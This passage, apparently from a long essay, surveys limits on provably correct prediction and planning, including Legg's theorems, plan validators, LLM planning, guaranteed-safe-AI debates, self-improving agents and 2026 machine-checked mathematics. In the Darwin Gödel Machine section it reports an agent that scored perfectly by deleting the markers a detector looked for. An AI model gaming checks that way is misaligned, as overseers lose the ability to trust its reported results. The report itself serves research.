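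The program that generates the sequence consists of *p* and a few lines that flip its predictions, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than *p*. Random predictions don't help much, because if *p* gives probabilities, the program can output whichever symbol *p* gives the lower probability, and *p* will then be right at most about half the time.

Sterkenburg traces this argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to create a formal logic of induction. Putnam argued that a method of induction should detect every computable pattern and be computable itself, and proved that no method can meet both conditions. Legg went further and measured how complex the defeating sequence has to be.

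This gives a lower bound on the complexity of powerful predictors. If *p* belongs to P*ₙ*, it learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, so the sequence that defeats it must have complexity above *n*. That sequence is at most a constant more complex than *p*, so *p* must have complexity of at least about *n*. What *p* learns while observing the sequence doesn't count towards its complexity, so a short program can't meet the bound by learning a lot.

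### Why such predictors exist

Legg also proves that every P*ₙ* has a member whose complexity is only slightly more than *n*. This predictor contains a number *h*, which is how many programs of up to *n* bits generate infinite sequences. After seeing *k* symbols, it does the following:

1. Run all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel until *h* of them have each produced *k* + 1 symbols.
2. Discard the outputs that don't match the *k* symbols seen so far.
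3. Take the first remaining program in alphabetical order and predict the next symbol in its output.

Programs that stop producing symbols eventually fall behind, so from some point on, the *h* programs are exactly the ones that continue for ever. Any of these that generate a different sequence eventually contradict the data, and once they all have, the predictor makes no more mistakes.

There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of up to *n* bits, so writing down *h* takes about *n* bits, and the rest of the predictor is short.

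But nobody knows *h*. An algorithm that computed it for every *n* would solve the halting problem. For *n* = 2,000 there are about 2²⁰⁰¹ possible values, each of which gives a different program. If the value is too high, the program eventually waits for ever, and if it is too low, the program may stop waiting before the right output appears. Legg's proof shows that one of these programs works but does not identify it.

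### Why nobody can prove that one works

Legg's main theorem applies to any consistent formal system F that can express statements of the form "*p* belongs to P*ₙ*". For each such system, there is a number *m* such that F cannot prove any true statement of this form in which *n* is greater than *m*.

The proof resembles the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. It uses a program that searches the proofs in F until it finds one showing that some *p* belongs to P*ₙ*, and then outputs *p*. The program contains the rules of F, a proof checker and the number *n*. Only *n* varies, and it takes few bits to write down, so the program stays short as *n* grows.

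If the search succeeded, a short program would have produced *p*, so *p* would have low complexity. But every member of P*ₙ* has a complexity of about *n* or more. For large enough *n* this is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

For example, suppose that the rules and the checking code take 900 bits and that the constant in the lower bound is 50. With *n* = 2,000, specifying *n* takes about 20 more bits, so the search program is about 920 bits long. Anything it outputs has a complexity of at most about 920 bits, but every member of P₂₀₀₀ has a complexity of at least 1,950 bits.

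The argument assumes that F proves only true statements about predictors, which is a slightly stronger assumption than consistency. Consistency is enough if F can prove the lower bound on complexity, as standard set theory can.

Legg estimates that *m* would be on the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of formal system and programming language, though he doesn't derive this figure. If he is right, the limit applies even to predictors for the sequences that a few hundred bytes of code can generate.

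For *n* = 2,000, mathematicians can prove that at least one of those 2²⁰⁰¹ programs belongs to P₂₀₀₀, but they can't prove that any particular one does. If they added the true value of *h* as an axiom, they could prove that the corresponding program works. But the axiom would contain about 2,000 bits of information, and nobody has a general way of finding such axioms.

### Legg's conclusions

Legg concludes that no computable theory of prediction can be both elegant and highly general, as Solomonoff's incomputable theory is. Complex algorithms are already difficult to analyse, and a complete analysis is impossible once their complexity exceeds *m*. He therefore expects the development of very general predictors to become "mainly an experimental endeavour".

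He extends this to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take. An agent has to predict which actions will be rewarded, so he argues that very powerful agents must also be complex, and that we can't discover extremely powerful ones through mathematics.

But experiments can't establish that a program belongs to Pₙ either. Learning means making no mistakes after some point, and a program that has been right a trillion times in a row may be wrong the next time. Researchers might build a member of P₂₀₀₀ by luck, but they couldn't confirm it by proof or testing. Experiments can measure how well a predictor does on the data people give it, which is more useful to know.

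*On the Limits of Learning with Computational Models* (Legg, Poland and Zeugmann, 2008) compares these negative results with guarantees for Bayesian learners. A Bayesian learner starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a weight and adjusts the weights as data arrive. Its error measures the gap between predicted and true probabilities. Suppose the true hypothesis is on the list with a starting weight of *w*. If the learner averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, its expected total error over an infinite sequence is at most the natural logarithm of 1/*w*. If it always follows the hypothesis with the highest weight, the bound is 21/*w*. With *w* = 1/1,000, the bounds are about 7 and 21,000. In many important cases, however, the second method does much better than its bound.

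These guarantees fail if the true hypothesis isn't on the list. A list of all computable hypotheses would be more likely to contain it, but then the learner would no longer be computable. Legg and colleagues conclude that there is "no hope" for an algorithm people can run that can learn any computable data. They are right, and Putnam's argument is enough to prove it. However, they leave out a lemma from Legg's original paper that makes the result look much less discouraging.

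### Which sequences are hard to learn

For every *n*, Legg constructs a single sequence of complexity about *n* that no predictor shorter than *n* bits can learn. At each step, the program generating the sequence finds a predictor under *n* bits that has made the fewest mistakes so far, and outputs the opposite of its prediction. There are finitely many predictors shorter than *n* bits, and each step adds a mistake to one with the fewest, so every one of them makes infinitely many mistakes.

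Legg's Lemma 6.2 shows that sequences like this are practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can generate the first *n* symbols in fewer than 2ⁿ steps whenever *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* symbols, the predictor runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. It keeps the programs that have reproduced the data and produced one more symbol, then predicts the extra symbol produced by the first of them in alphabetical order.

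Once *n* is large enough, the predictor always keeps the program that generates the sequence. Only finitely many programs come before that one in alphabetical order, and each can cause only one mistake, because a wrong symbol disqualifies it. The predictor therefore eventually stops making mistakes.

A short predictor still exists if the limit of 2ⁿ steps is replaced by any faster-growing computable limit, such as 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Predictors therefore have to be complex only for sequences that take an enormous time to generate.

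In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, Hibbard compares the 2ⁿ limit with the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations. For *n* above 400, 2ⁿ exceeds that number. Hibbard concludes that Lemma 6.2 gives an elegant universal predictor for any sequence our universe can generate, although the universe couldn't run it.

The predictor is far too slow. It tries about 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. At a billion steps a second, it would take over an hour to predict the 21st symbol and about 146 years to predict the 31st. It also only tries programs no longer than the data, so it would need at least 100 symbols before it could learn a sequence whose shortest program has 100 bits.

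### When the predictor has to be fast

Lemma 6.2 therefore doesn't remove the difficulty for predictors that people can use. Legg points out that his lower bound also holds for complexity measures that account for running time. Flipping a prediction takes almost no time, so if a predictor takes a millisecond per symbol, the sequence that defeats it also takes about a millisecond per symbol to generate. Every practical predictor therefore fails on some sequence that is also practical to generate. In 1995 *Strong Determinism vs. Computability* made a similar point, that every universal predictor is too slow for certain tasks, such as predicting its own fastest actions.

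The unprovability theorem doesn't carry over as easily. Its proof uses a search program that is short but may run for an extremely long time, so the program might not be simple under a measure that counted time. For sequences within the 2ⁿ limit, unprovability fails, because Lemma 6.2 proves that a particular predictor learns them all.

Legg also suggests restricting both the predictors and the programs that generate the sequences, and taking into account how quickly a predictor learns. He expects this to be much harder to analyse. A theorem of this kind would be more relevant to AI, but his paper doesn't contain one.

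### Opponents who can predict the predictor

People face opponents who try to be unpredictable, for instance in war and in financial markets, so the sequences that defeat a fast predictor are less contrived than they may seem. Each is the work of a program that runs the predictor and does the opposite. Hibbard studies such contests as a game between a predictor, which tries to match the other side's next symbol, and an *evader*, which sees the predictions and tries to avoid matching them.

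Hibbard adapts Lemma 6.2 to prove that for any computable time limit, some predictor eventually wins every round against any evader that keeps within the limit. The same is true with the roles reversed. Either side can therefore win if it has enough computing power to simulate every possible opponent, and Hibbard describes the game as an arms race.

He also tested simple programs that used lookup tables to learn their opponent's habits. A program's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost. Over a wide range of settings, one side eventually got all the memory and kept it. More frequent random choices made the game stable, as one would expect, because a random player wins half the rounds against any opponent. The arms race in these experiments depended partly on the rule that winners get more memory.

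Hibbard also discusses a dispute between Legg and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to design an AI that could be proven friendly to people. Legg argued that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he wanted to prove only that its intentions would stay friendly. Hibbard sides with Legg because intentions have to be carried out in the physical world.

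Hibbard's objection does not apply to a proof that a program never sends a certain command, because that proof is about the program alone and requires no prediction of what happens outside it. The objection is stronger if "friendly" means that the system's actions turn out well for people, since a proof of that would need assumptions about how the world responds.

### Whether intelligence requires learning every sequence

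Legg's theorem supports the claim that intelligence needs unprovable algorithms only if intelligent beings must belong to P*ₙ* for some large *n*, and people almost certainly don't. A sequence with a 1 at positions 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and 0s everywhere else, has low complexity because a few lines of code can generate it.

Nothing with a fixed amount of memory can learn this sequence. Such a system has finitely many internal states, so in a long enough run of 0s it returns to an earlier state and starts repeating its predictions. It then either misses the 1 at the end of the run or predicts 1s that don't come, and it makes one of these errors in every longer run. A human brain has limited memory, so an unaided person would fail too. Somebody with an unlimited supply of paper could keep count, but some sequences of complexity below 1,000 would still take far too long to calculate.

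Legg's definition of learning also has little to do with usefulness. Under it, a weather forecaster who is right 95% of the time for ever never learns the sequence, while one who is wrong every day for a billion years and right from then on does. Neither humans nor useful machines need to meet this standard, so the fact that nobody can prove they meet it isn't evidence of a defect.

A defender of Legg could say that his theorem was about the hope for a universal method and does show why that hope fails. Sterkenburg draws a similar lesson about Solomonoff induction, which some researchers want to treat as an ideal that practical methods should approximate. He objects that every computable approximation loses the universal reliability that made Solomonoff induction an ideal. Almost anything can also count as an approximation, because for any computable predictor one can choose a programming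 language that makes it look like one. He thinks researchers should instead ask what assumptions a learning method makes and what kinds of data those assumptions suit.

More modest guarantees are still possible. Sterkenburg describes a theorem about methods that combine the predictions of a pool of predictors, giving more weight to those that have done well. Suppose each predictor gives a probability for the next symbol, and its loss is one bit if it gave the actual symbol a probability of one half, two bits if it gave a quarter, and so on. If the pool contains a million predictors with equal starting weights, the combined method's total loss is never more than 20 bits greater than that of the best predictor. This holds for every sequence, including one designed to defeat the combined method, and the proof takes only a few lines.

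## The view that answers can be proven correct when algorithms cannot

The theorems of Turing, Gödel and Legg concern algorithms that must be right about every input. Someone with a task usually has one input and wants one right answer, and it may be possible to prove that answer correct even if nobody can prove anything about the program that found it. Supporters of this view accept an answer from any program, provided it comes with a *certificate*, extra output that lets a simple checker confirm the answer without trusting the program.

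### Checking a plan

A plan is its own certificate. A *plan validator* starts from the initial state. For each action in order, it checks that the preconditions hold, then deletes and adds facts as the action specifies. After the last action, it checks that the goal holds.

In Sussman's anomaly, C is on A, B is on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. Suppose a program proposes the following plan:

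| Step | Action | Preconditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move C from A to the table | C is clear; C is on A | Both hold. A is now clear |
| 2 | Move A from the table to B | A is clear; B is clear; A is on the table | All hold. B is no longer clear |
| 3 | Move B from the table to C | B is clear; C is clear; B is on the table | B is not clear, so the validator rejects the plan |

If the program swaps the last two steps, every precondition holds, the goal is true at the end, and the validator accepts the plan.

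The validator never searches, so its running time is proportional to the length of the plan. A plan of 1,000 actions that each mention ten facts takes about 10,000 look-ups, however many states the task has. The check is the same whether the plan came from a proven planner, a person or a guess.

*Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* (Dold, Helmert and colleagues, 2025) reports that planning researchers routinely check plans this way. A validator can have bugs too, but it is much smaller than a modern planner, so proving it correct is more realistic. *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems* (Wang and Abdulaziz, 2025) reports that researchers have proven validators correct both for basic planning and for planning with actions that take time and overlap.

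### An unproven generator with a sound checker

A validator can check the output of a program that guesses. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model suggests a plan, and a set of critics, including a validator, examines it. If the critics find faults, they send them back to the model, which tries again.

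Every plan that passes a sound critic is valid, so the whole system is sound even though the language model isn't. Whether the system is complete depends on the model. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of being valid, 50 attempts would produce at least one valid plan 99.5% of the time, and the critic would accept it. If the model never generates a valid plan for a certain kind of task, further attempts don't help, and the system can't determine whether the task is impossible.

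The critic has to be separate from the model. When Kambhampati's group had GPT-4, a 2023 model, criticise its own attempts at colouring the points of a network, the results got worse because it rejected correct colourings and ended with wrong ones. Newer models may be better at checking their own work, but a model's approval of an answer still doesn't prove the answer correct.

Somebody also has to give the validator a description of the actions. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that language models can draft this description and people can correct it. The guarantee then depends on how well people correct the draft.

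### A sound search with an unproven guide

In the second design, the language model writes code that guides the search for a plan, but doesn't write any of the plan itself. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) asked models to write heuristics for greedy best-first search. For each of eight planning domains, they sent a model the same request 25 times. Each reply was a Python program that estimates how many actions a state is from the goal. They tried all 25 programs on 99 training tasks, kept the one that solved the most, and tested it on 90 new tasks, many of them far larger. In Blocksworld, the largest new task had 488 blocks, compared with 29 in training.

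The best heuristics came from DeepSeek R1, a model designed to reason at length before answering. They ran in a simple teaching planner written in Python, and yet they solved more tasks than the standard heuristics did in a highly optimised planner written in C++, a much faster language:

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| None (breadth-first search) | Python | 120 |
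| FF's delete relaxation | Python | 243 |
| FF's delete relaxation | C++ | 295 |
| Best of six traditional heuristics | C++ | 324 |
| Statistical learning for each domain | C++ | 371 |
| Written by DeepSeek R1 | Python | 373 |

In one domain, an agent walks down a one-way corridor, picking up single-use spanners to tighten nuts at the far end. A planner that ignores delete lists treats spanners as reusable, so one seems to be enough and the planner doesn't detect when the agent has left too many behind. R1's heuristic assigns each nut its own spanner and adds a large penalty if there are too few spanners. It solved 70 of the 90 tasks, and FF's heuristic solved 30. But in a domain about robots painting floor tiles, R1 solved four tasks and FF solved ten.

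Nobody has proved anything about R1's heuristics, and Corrêa and colleagues note that some of them overestimate the distance to the goal. About one in twelve of the programs R1 wrote crashed on every training task. But greedy best-first search keeps its usual guarantees with any heuristic that never causes it to discard a solvable state. LLM-Modulo, by contrast, finds a valid plan only if the model generates it.

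*Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) describes a similar system for tasks that involve numbers, and it often matches the best specialised planners. People can write the task as a computer program, which makes complicated actions easier to describe. The guarantee still covers only the task as written, so a mistake in that program leads to valid plans for the wrong task.

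### Certificates that no plan exists

Some tasks have only exponentially long plans, and even validating these takes exponentially long. When a planner reports that no plan exists, the validator has nothing to simulate.

Wang and Abdulaziz point out that certificates of unsolvability can be exponentially long unless NP equals PSPACE. The same is true of evidence that a task is solvable, because deciding either question is PSPACE-complete. The limit also applies to certificates that no shorter plan exists.

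Many tasks do have short certificates, though. These often rely on an *invariant*, a statement that is true at the start and that no action can make false. Take the delivery task in which the truck needs four drives but has only three units of fuel. An invariant is "there is less fuel left than the number of drives still needed". Proving that the task is impossible takes three steps:

1. The invariant is true at the start, because three is less than four.
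2. No action makes it false. A drive uses one unit of fuel and reduces the number of drives needed by at most one, and loading and unloading change neither.
3. It is false whenever the goal holds, because no more drives are needed and there can't be less than zero fuel.

This proof is no longer for a road with a thousand towns, although the number of states is much greater.

Dold and colleagues use the same idea to certify that a plan is optimal. Their invariants also include the cost so far. With enough fuel, the delivery takes six actions, and one invariant is "the actions taken so far plus the actions still needed come to at least six". They show how to make A* search produce such a proof with modest extra work. The proofs consist of inequalities, which an existing program can check. Dold and colleagues believe the method will work for many other kinds of planner, but haven't yet proved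 this.

Checking one of these certificates takes time polynomial in the sizes of the task and the certificate, so it is still slow if the certificate is huge. A search that has to rule out billions of states one by one will usually produce a very long certificate.

Wang and Abdulaziz certify that planning tasks are unsolvable when actions have durations, as when an agent might have to mend fuses in a dark cellar before its matches burn out. The best planners would need substantial changes to produce certificates, so they instead translate each task into a network of simple machines with clocks and give it to a fast, unproven program that does produce them. They proved the translation correct and used a certificate checker that others had proved correct, which leaves only the search unproven.

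Such proofs apply only to the task as specified. A validator can prove that a plan delivers the parcel in the model, but not that the road between B and C is open today.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want guarantees of this kind for AI systems that act in the world. Their approach has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
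- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

They argue that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as operators of other safety-critical equipment already must. They also think that systems with such guarantees could compete with systems without them.

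Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs need completely specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like a complete set. Even with complete rules, he argues, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions, which would be very hard to collect. He is puzzled that advocates dismiss limits engineers have understood for decades.

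In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, the AI researcher Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about proposals that need proofs about biology. He says such proofs would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He welcomes tools and software with proofs of correctness, but doesn't regard them as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks anyone who built only such tools and software, instead of generally capable AI, would lose out to competitors.

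These objections are strong against any attempt to prove that an AI system will never harm people, but weaker against narrower guarantees. For instance, one might prove that a chemical plant's controller never opens two particular valves at once, provided the valves obey its commands. The proof doesn't require a theory of chemistry, and engineers can test the assumption about the valves. But many of the dangers people worry about, such as an AI system that manipulates its users or designs a pathogen, can't be reduced to a list of forbidden commands.

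Supporters can also reply that engineers have rarely used formal proofs because writing them took so much work, and that AI is greatly reducing that work. The mathematical results of 2026 are good evidence that it is. They don't answer Dickson's main objection, because even an easily written proof is no use without an accurate world model to prove things about. No company is known to have released a general-purpose AI system with a certificate of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

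### Two self-improving machines

Turing wanted machines that alter their own instructions, which raises the question of how to tell whether an alteration is an improvement. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that the machine should prove that each alteration is an improvement before making it. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that contains axioms about its own hardware and code, along with a *utility function*, a formula that scores its performance. One part of the program searches for a proof that a particular rewrite of its code would increase its utility. As soon as it finds one, the program makes the change. The program can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

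Schmidhuber argues that each such rewrite is the best available, because the proof has to show that making it now is better than continuing to look for other rewrites.

The weakness is that a rewrite may be useful without being provably useful. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber writes that if no rewrite is provably useful, "humans will not find one either". That is true only if humans must justify the rewrite from the same axioms, and they might instead find a useful one by trying it out.

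Gödel's second theorem also makes it difficult for a machine to justify rewriting itself. The rewritten machine will act on whatever it proves, so approving the rewrite seems to require trusting that its proofs are true, which a consistent system can't prove about itself. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in 2014 that, in one formal model, a self-modifying agent can therefore fail to justify even obviously safe rewrites.

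Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Godel Machine*, replace the proof with tests. Their system is a collection of coding agents, programs that use a language model to write and edit software. In each round, the system has some of the agents modify their own code, then tests the resulting new agents on programming tasks. It keeps those that can still edit code, even if they score worse than the agents they came from, because a change that doesn't help at first may lead to a better one later.

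The first agent solved 20.0% of the tasks in a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model never changed, so the gains came from the code around it, such as better tools for editing files. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

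In exchange, Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave up any guarantee that a change is an improvement, let alone the best one. A score on a few hundred tasks only estimates how well an agent will do on other tasks, and picking the highest of many scores makes that estimate slightly too high. Their agents also couldn't rewrite the procedure that chose parents and maintained the collection of agents.

Tests can also reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, Zhang, Hu and colleagues asked the system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detection code looked for. Requiring a proof wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because a Gödel machine with that score as its utility function could have made the same change after proving that it was an improvement by that measure.

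Later systems have continued to rely on tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses which agents to develop by how productive their descendants are, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two others, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

Some guarantees can still hold after this kind of self-modification. If a self-improving planner must pass every plan through a validator that it can't alter, the plans it outputs remain valid however often it rewrites the rest of its code.

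### Machine-checked mathematics in 2026

Mathematics suits this approach because it needs no model of the physical world. Although provability is undecidable, checking a formal proof is mechanical. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, conclude from this that finding proofs will remain hard for computers, as it is for people. They describe the AI successes they examined as brute-force searches, which can settle only statements that a finite search could confirm. They expect the same of foreseeable results.

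In February 2026, OpenAI tried a model on ten research-level problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. On 1 August, the company announced solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to the model, while OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness. This time all ten solutions came with proofs in Lean, and Quartz reported that none contained "sorry", the word that marks a missing step in Lean.

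On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts form 372 families of related results. If each family answers one problem, the model solved fewer than one in ten. That rate is compatible with Dean and Naibo's view that finding proofs is hard in general, but the results make their forecast about particular open questions look too pessimistic.

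Only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. OpenAI warned that some of the others could contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the day after their release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error, the kind of mistake Lean is designed to catch, had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected the other two. The company also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but worries about the ones without Lean proofs, as quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

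A Lean proof may also differ from the paper it comes with. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. The computer may therefore not have checked the argument in the paper.

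The public leaderboard for Lean proofs written by AI sensibly divides the work between people, who review each problem before it is listed, and a program, which checks every submitted solution.

Checking a proof also doesn't show how it was found. OpenAI said that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but outsiders can't test that claim without access to the model.

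On 26 October, OpenAI announced a disproof of the *exponential time hypothesis*. The hypothesis implies that the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. If the disproof is right, some algorithm solves 3-SAT with *n* variables in about 1.001ⁿ steps, and the same is true for any other base above 1. That would surprise most theorists, but it wouldn't show that P equals NP, because such algorithms could still take longer than any polynomial. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI released the model's output so that experts could examine it.

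The company announced another result the same day, about the Yang–Mills equations in physics. It is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so nobody outside can check it yet.

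## How well language models plan, and what that shows

Large language models are a useful test for this dispute because nobody has proven that they plan correctly, and each step they take uses a limited amount of computation. A model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The computation for each token depends on the length of the text so far, not on the difficulty of the question. Sikka and Sikka (2025) measured this on a small model in *Hallucination Stations*. A 17-token request to explain renewable energy and a 17-token number puzzle each took 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations.

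If good planning required a method with guarantees, or a great deal of computation at every step, these systems should be bad at it.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and sends these lists through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called *attention* lets every position draw on information from earlier positions. One trip through the stack is called a *pass* and produces one new token.

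Theorists compare a pass to a circuit of logic gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys results that place a single pass in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 when more than half of its inputs are 1. The circuit can be wider for longer inputs, but its depth stays the same.

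Fixed depth is a handicap when each step depends on the one before. Suppose a ball is under one of five cups and somebody repeatedly swaps two of the cups. The natural way to find the ball after a thousand swaps is to follow it through them in order, but a transformer has the same number of layers for a thousand swaps as for ten. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, explain that one pass can't solve every problem of this kind at every length, or always determine whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Both limits assume that TC⁰ is smaller than certain other classes, which nobody has proven. As Kolaitis and Sengupta point out, TC⁰ might even equal P.

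Following a plan is much like following the ball, because the facts after each action depend on the facts before it. One pass is therefore probably not enough to check a long plan, let alone find one.

### What written-out steps add

However, a model makes a new pass for every token, and each pass can use the tokens already written. In the cup game, the model can write down where the ball is after each swap, so each pass deals with only one swap. Writing out steps like this is called *chain of thought*. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to do this before they answer.

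How much this helps depends on the number of steps compared with *n*, the length of the input:

| Written-out steps | What a transformer can solve | What the limit concerns |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | One pass |
| About log *n* | Little or nothing more; probably not the one-way streets problem | Whole process |
| About *n* | Anything a finite-state machine can, including the cup game, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time | Whole process |
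| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P | Whole process |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can | Whole process |

In the proofs behind the last two rows, the transformer simulates a Turing machine. For each step, it writes down the machine's state, the symbol written and the direction the head moves. It never stores the tape, so to find the symbol under the head, it adds up the past moves to get the head's position, finds the last time the head was there and looks up what the machine wrote. For example, if the head has moved right, right and left, it is one cell to the right of where it started. It was last there during the second step, so the current symbol is the one the machine wrote in that step.

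The fourth row implies that, unless P equals PSPACE, no transformer can solve every STRIPS task in a polynomial number of steps. The same limit applies to every polynomial-time program, not only to language models.

In practice, developers cap the number of steps. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) prove in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that the size of the cap matters even when it grows with the input. For example, allowing about *n*²·¹ steps instead of *n*² always makes some new problem solvable.

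The proof starts with budgets so far apart that older theorems already separate them. It then uses *padding*, adding dummy symbols to an input. A padded input is longer, so the same number of steps counts as a smaller power of its length. If two neighbouring budgets were equally powerful, padding would make the next pair up equally powerful too. Repeating this would make the widely separated budgets equally powerful, which contradicts the older theorems.

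The theorem doesn't identify which problems need the extra steps, and *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) notes that theorists know few lower bounds for particular problems. In *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025), Bavandpour, Huang and colleagues studied simplified transformers in which attention picks out a single position. They found that the number of steps these transformers need to multiply numbers, for instance, grows at least in proportion to the input's length.

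They also explain why stronger results are hard to get. A transformer can simulate a Turing machine step for step, so a proof that some problem needs *n*² written steps would also prove that Turing machines need that long. Theorists have struggled to prove such bounds, even for NP-complete problems. When plans are reasonably short, planning is in NP, so there is no proof that a model needs many more steps to find a plan than to read the task.

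All of this concerns what a transformer could do with ideal settings, which training may not find. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate such theorems to the behaviour of trained models. The written steps may also contribute less to the answer than they appear to. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) quotes a claim that much of the text is useless and can be removed. If so, real models use their steps less economically than the simulated Turing machine does.

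### The argument of "Hallucination Stations"

Sikka and Sikka estimate that a pass takes roughly *N*² × *d* operations, where *N* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *d* is the length of the list of numbers for each token. From this they draw a much broader conclusion, stated as a theorem, that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" in its response if the prompt contains a task of size *n*, smaller than *N*, that takes *n*³ steps or more. They count an accidentally correct answer as a hallucination too.

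Their proof uses the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems can be solved in a given amount of time but not in much less. They infer that agents can't reliably check each other's work on such tasks either.

The main flaw is that the argument applies a bound for one token to the whole response. The commenter hwayne, on the programming forum Lobsters, compares this to arguing that a processor can't sort a list because it does only a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

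Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for thinking that extra tokens don't help reasoning models. The first is that each pass still does the same limited amount of computation, which repeats the mistake of judging the whole process by a single pass. The second is that token budgets are far too small for many complex tasks. This reason does apply to the whole process, and Le and colleagues' theorem supports it in a general way, but a program that has to stop after an hour has the same kind of limit.

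The argument is weak even for a single pass. Since *n* is smaller than *N*, *n*³ can exceed *N*² × *d* only if the prompt has more than *d* tokens, and *d* is typically in the thousands. A task of size 16 in a 17-token prompt would need about 4,100 steps, but the small model performs 109 billion operations. The TC⁰ result explains much better what one pass can't do, because it limits sequential steps rather than total arithmetic.

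Some of the examples are also wrong. Sikka and Sikka mention listing every string of *k* tokens, which takes exponentially long because the list is exponentially long. They claim that finding how many such strings there are is just as hard. But with *n* tokens to choose from, the answer is *n*ᵏ, which takes fewer than *k* multiplications to compute.

hwayne objects that the paper confuses the time needed to solve a problem with the time needed to verify a solution. The objection is right about whether a plan is valid, which is easy to check. The paper's example is harder because it requires confirming that a tour of 20 cities is the shortest possible. The paper estimates that this means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but a standard exact method needs only about 400 million steps. That method still takes exponential time, so the paper is right that larger cases soon become impractical for language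 models and any other solver.

Other authors argue from undecidability that every language model must give false answers to some questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts this but disputes its practical importance, since a model can be wrong about infinitely many inputs that almost never come up.

### Early tests

Early experiments seemed to support the pessimists. In 2023 Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues published PlanBench, a set of planning tasks for language models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports that PlanBench's Blocksworld tasks have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 steps or fewer. Models of the time couldn't reliably solve even these simple tasks. When researchers replaced the names in the tasks with meaningless ones, some models solved none.

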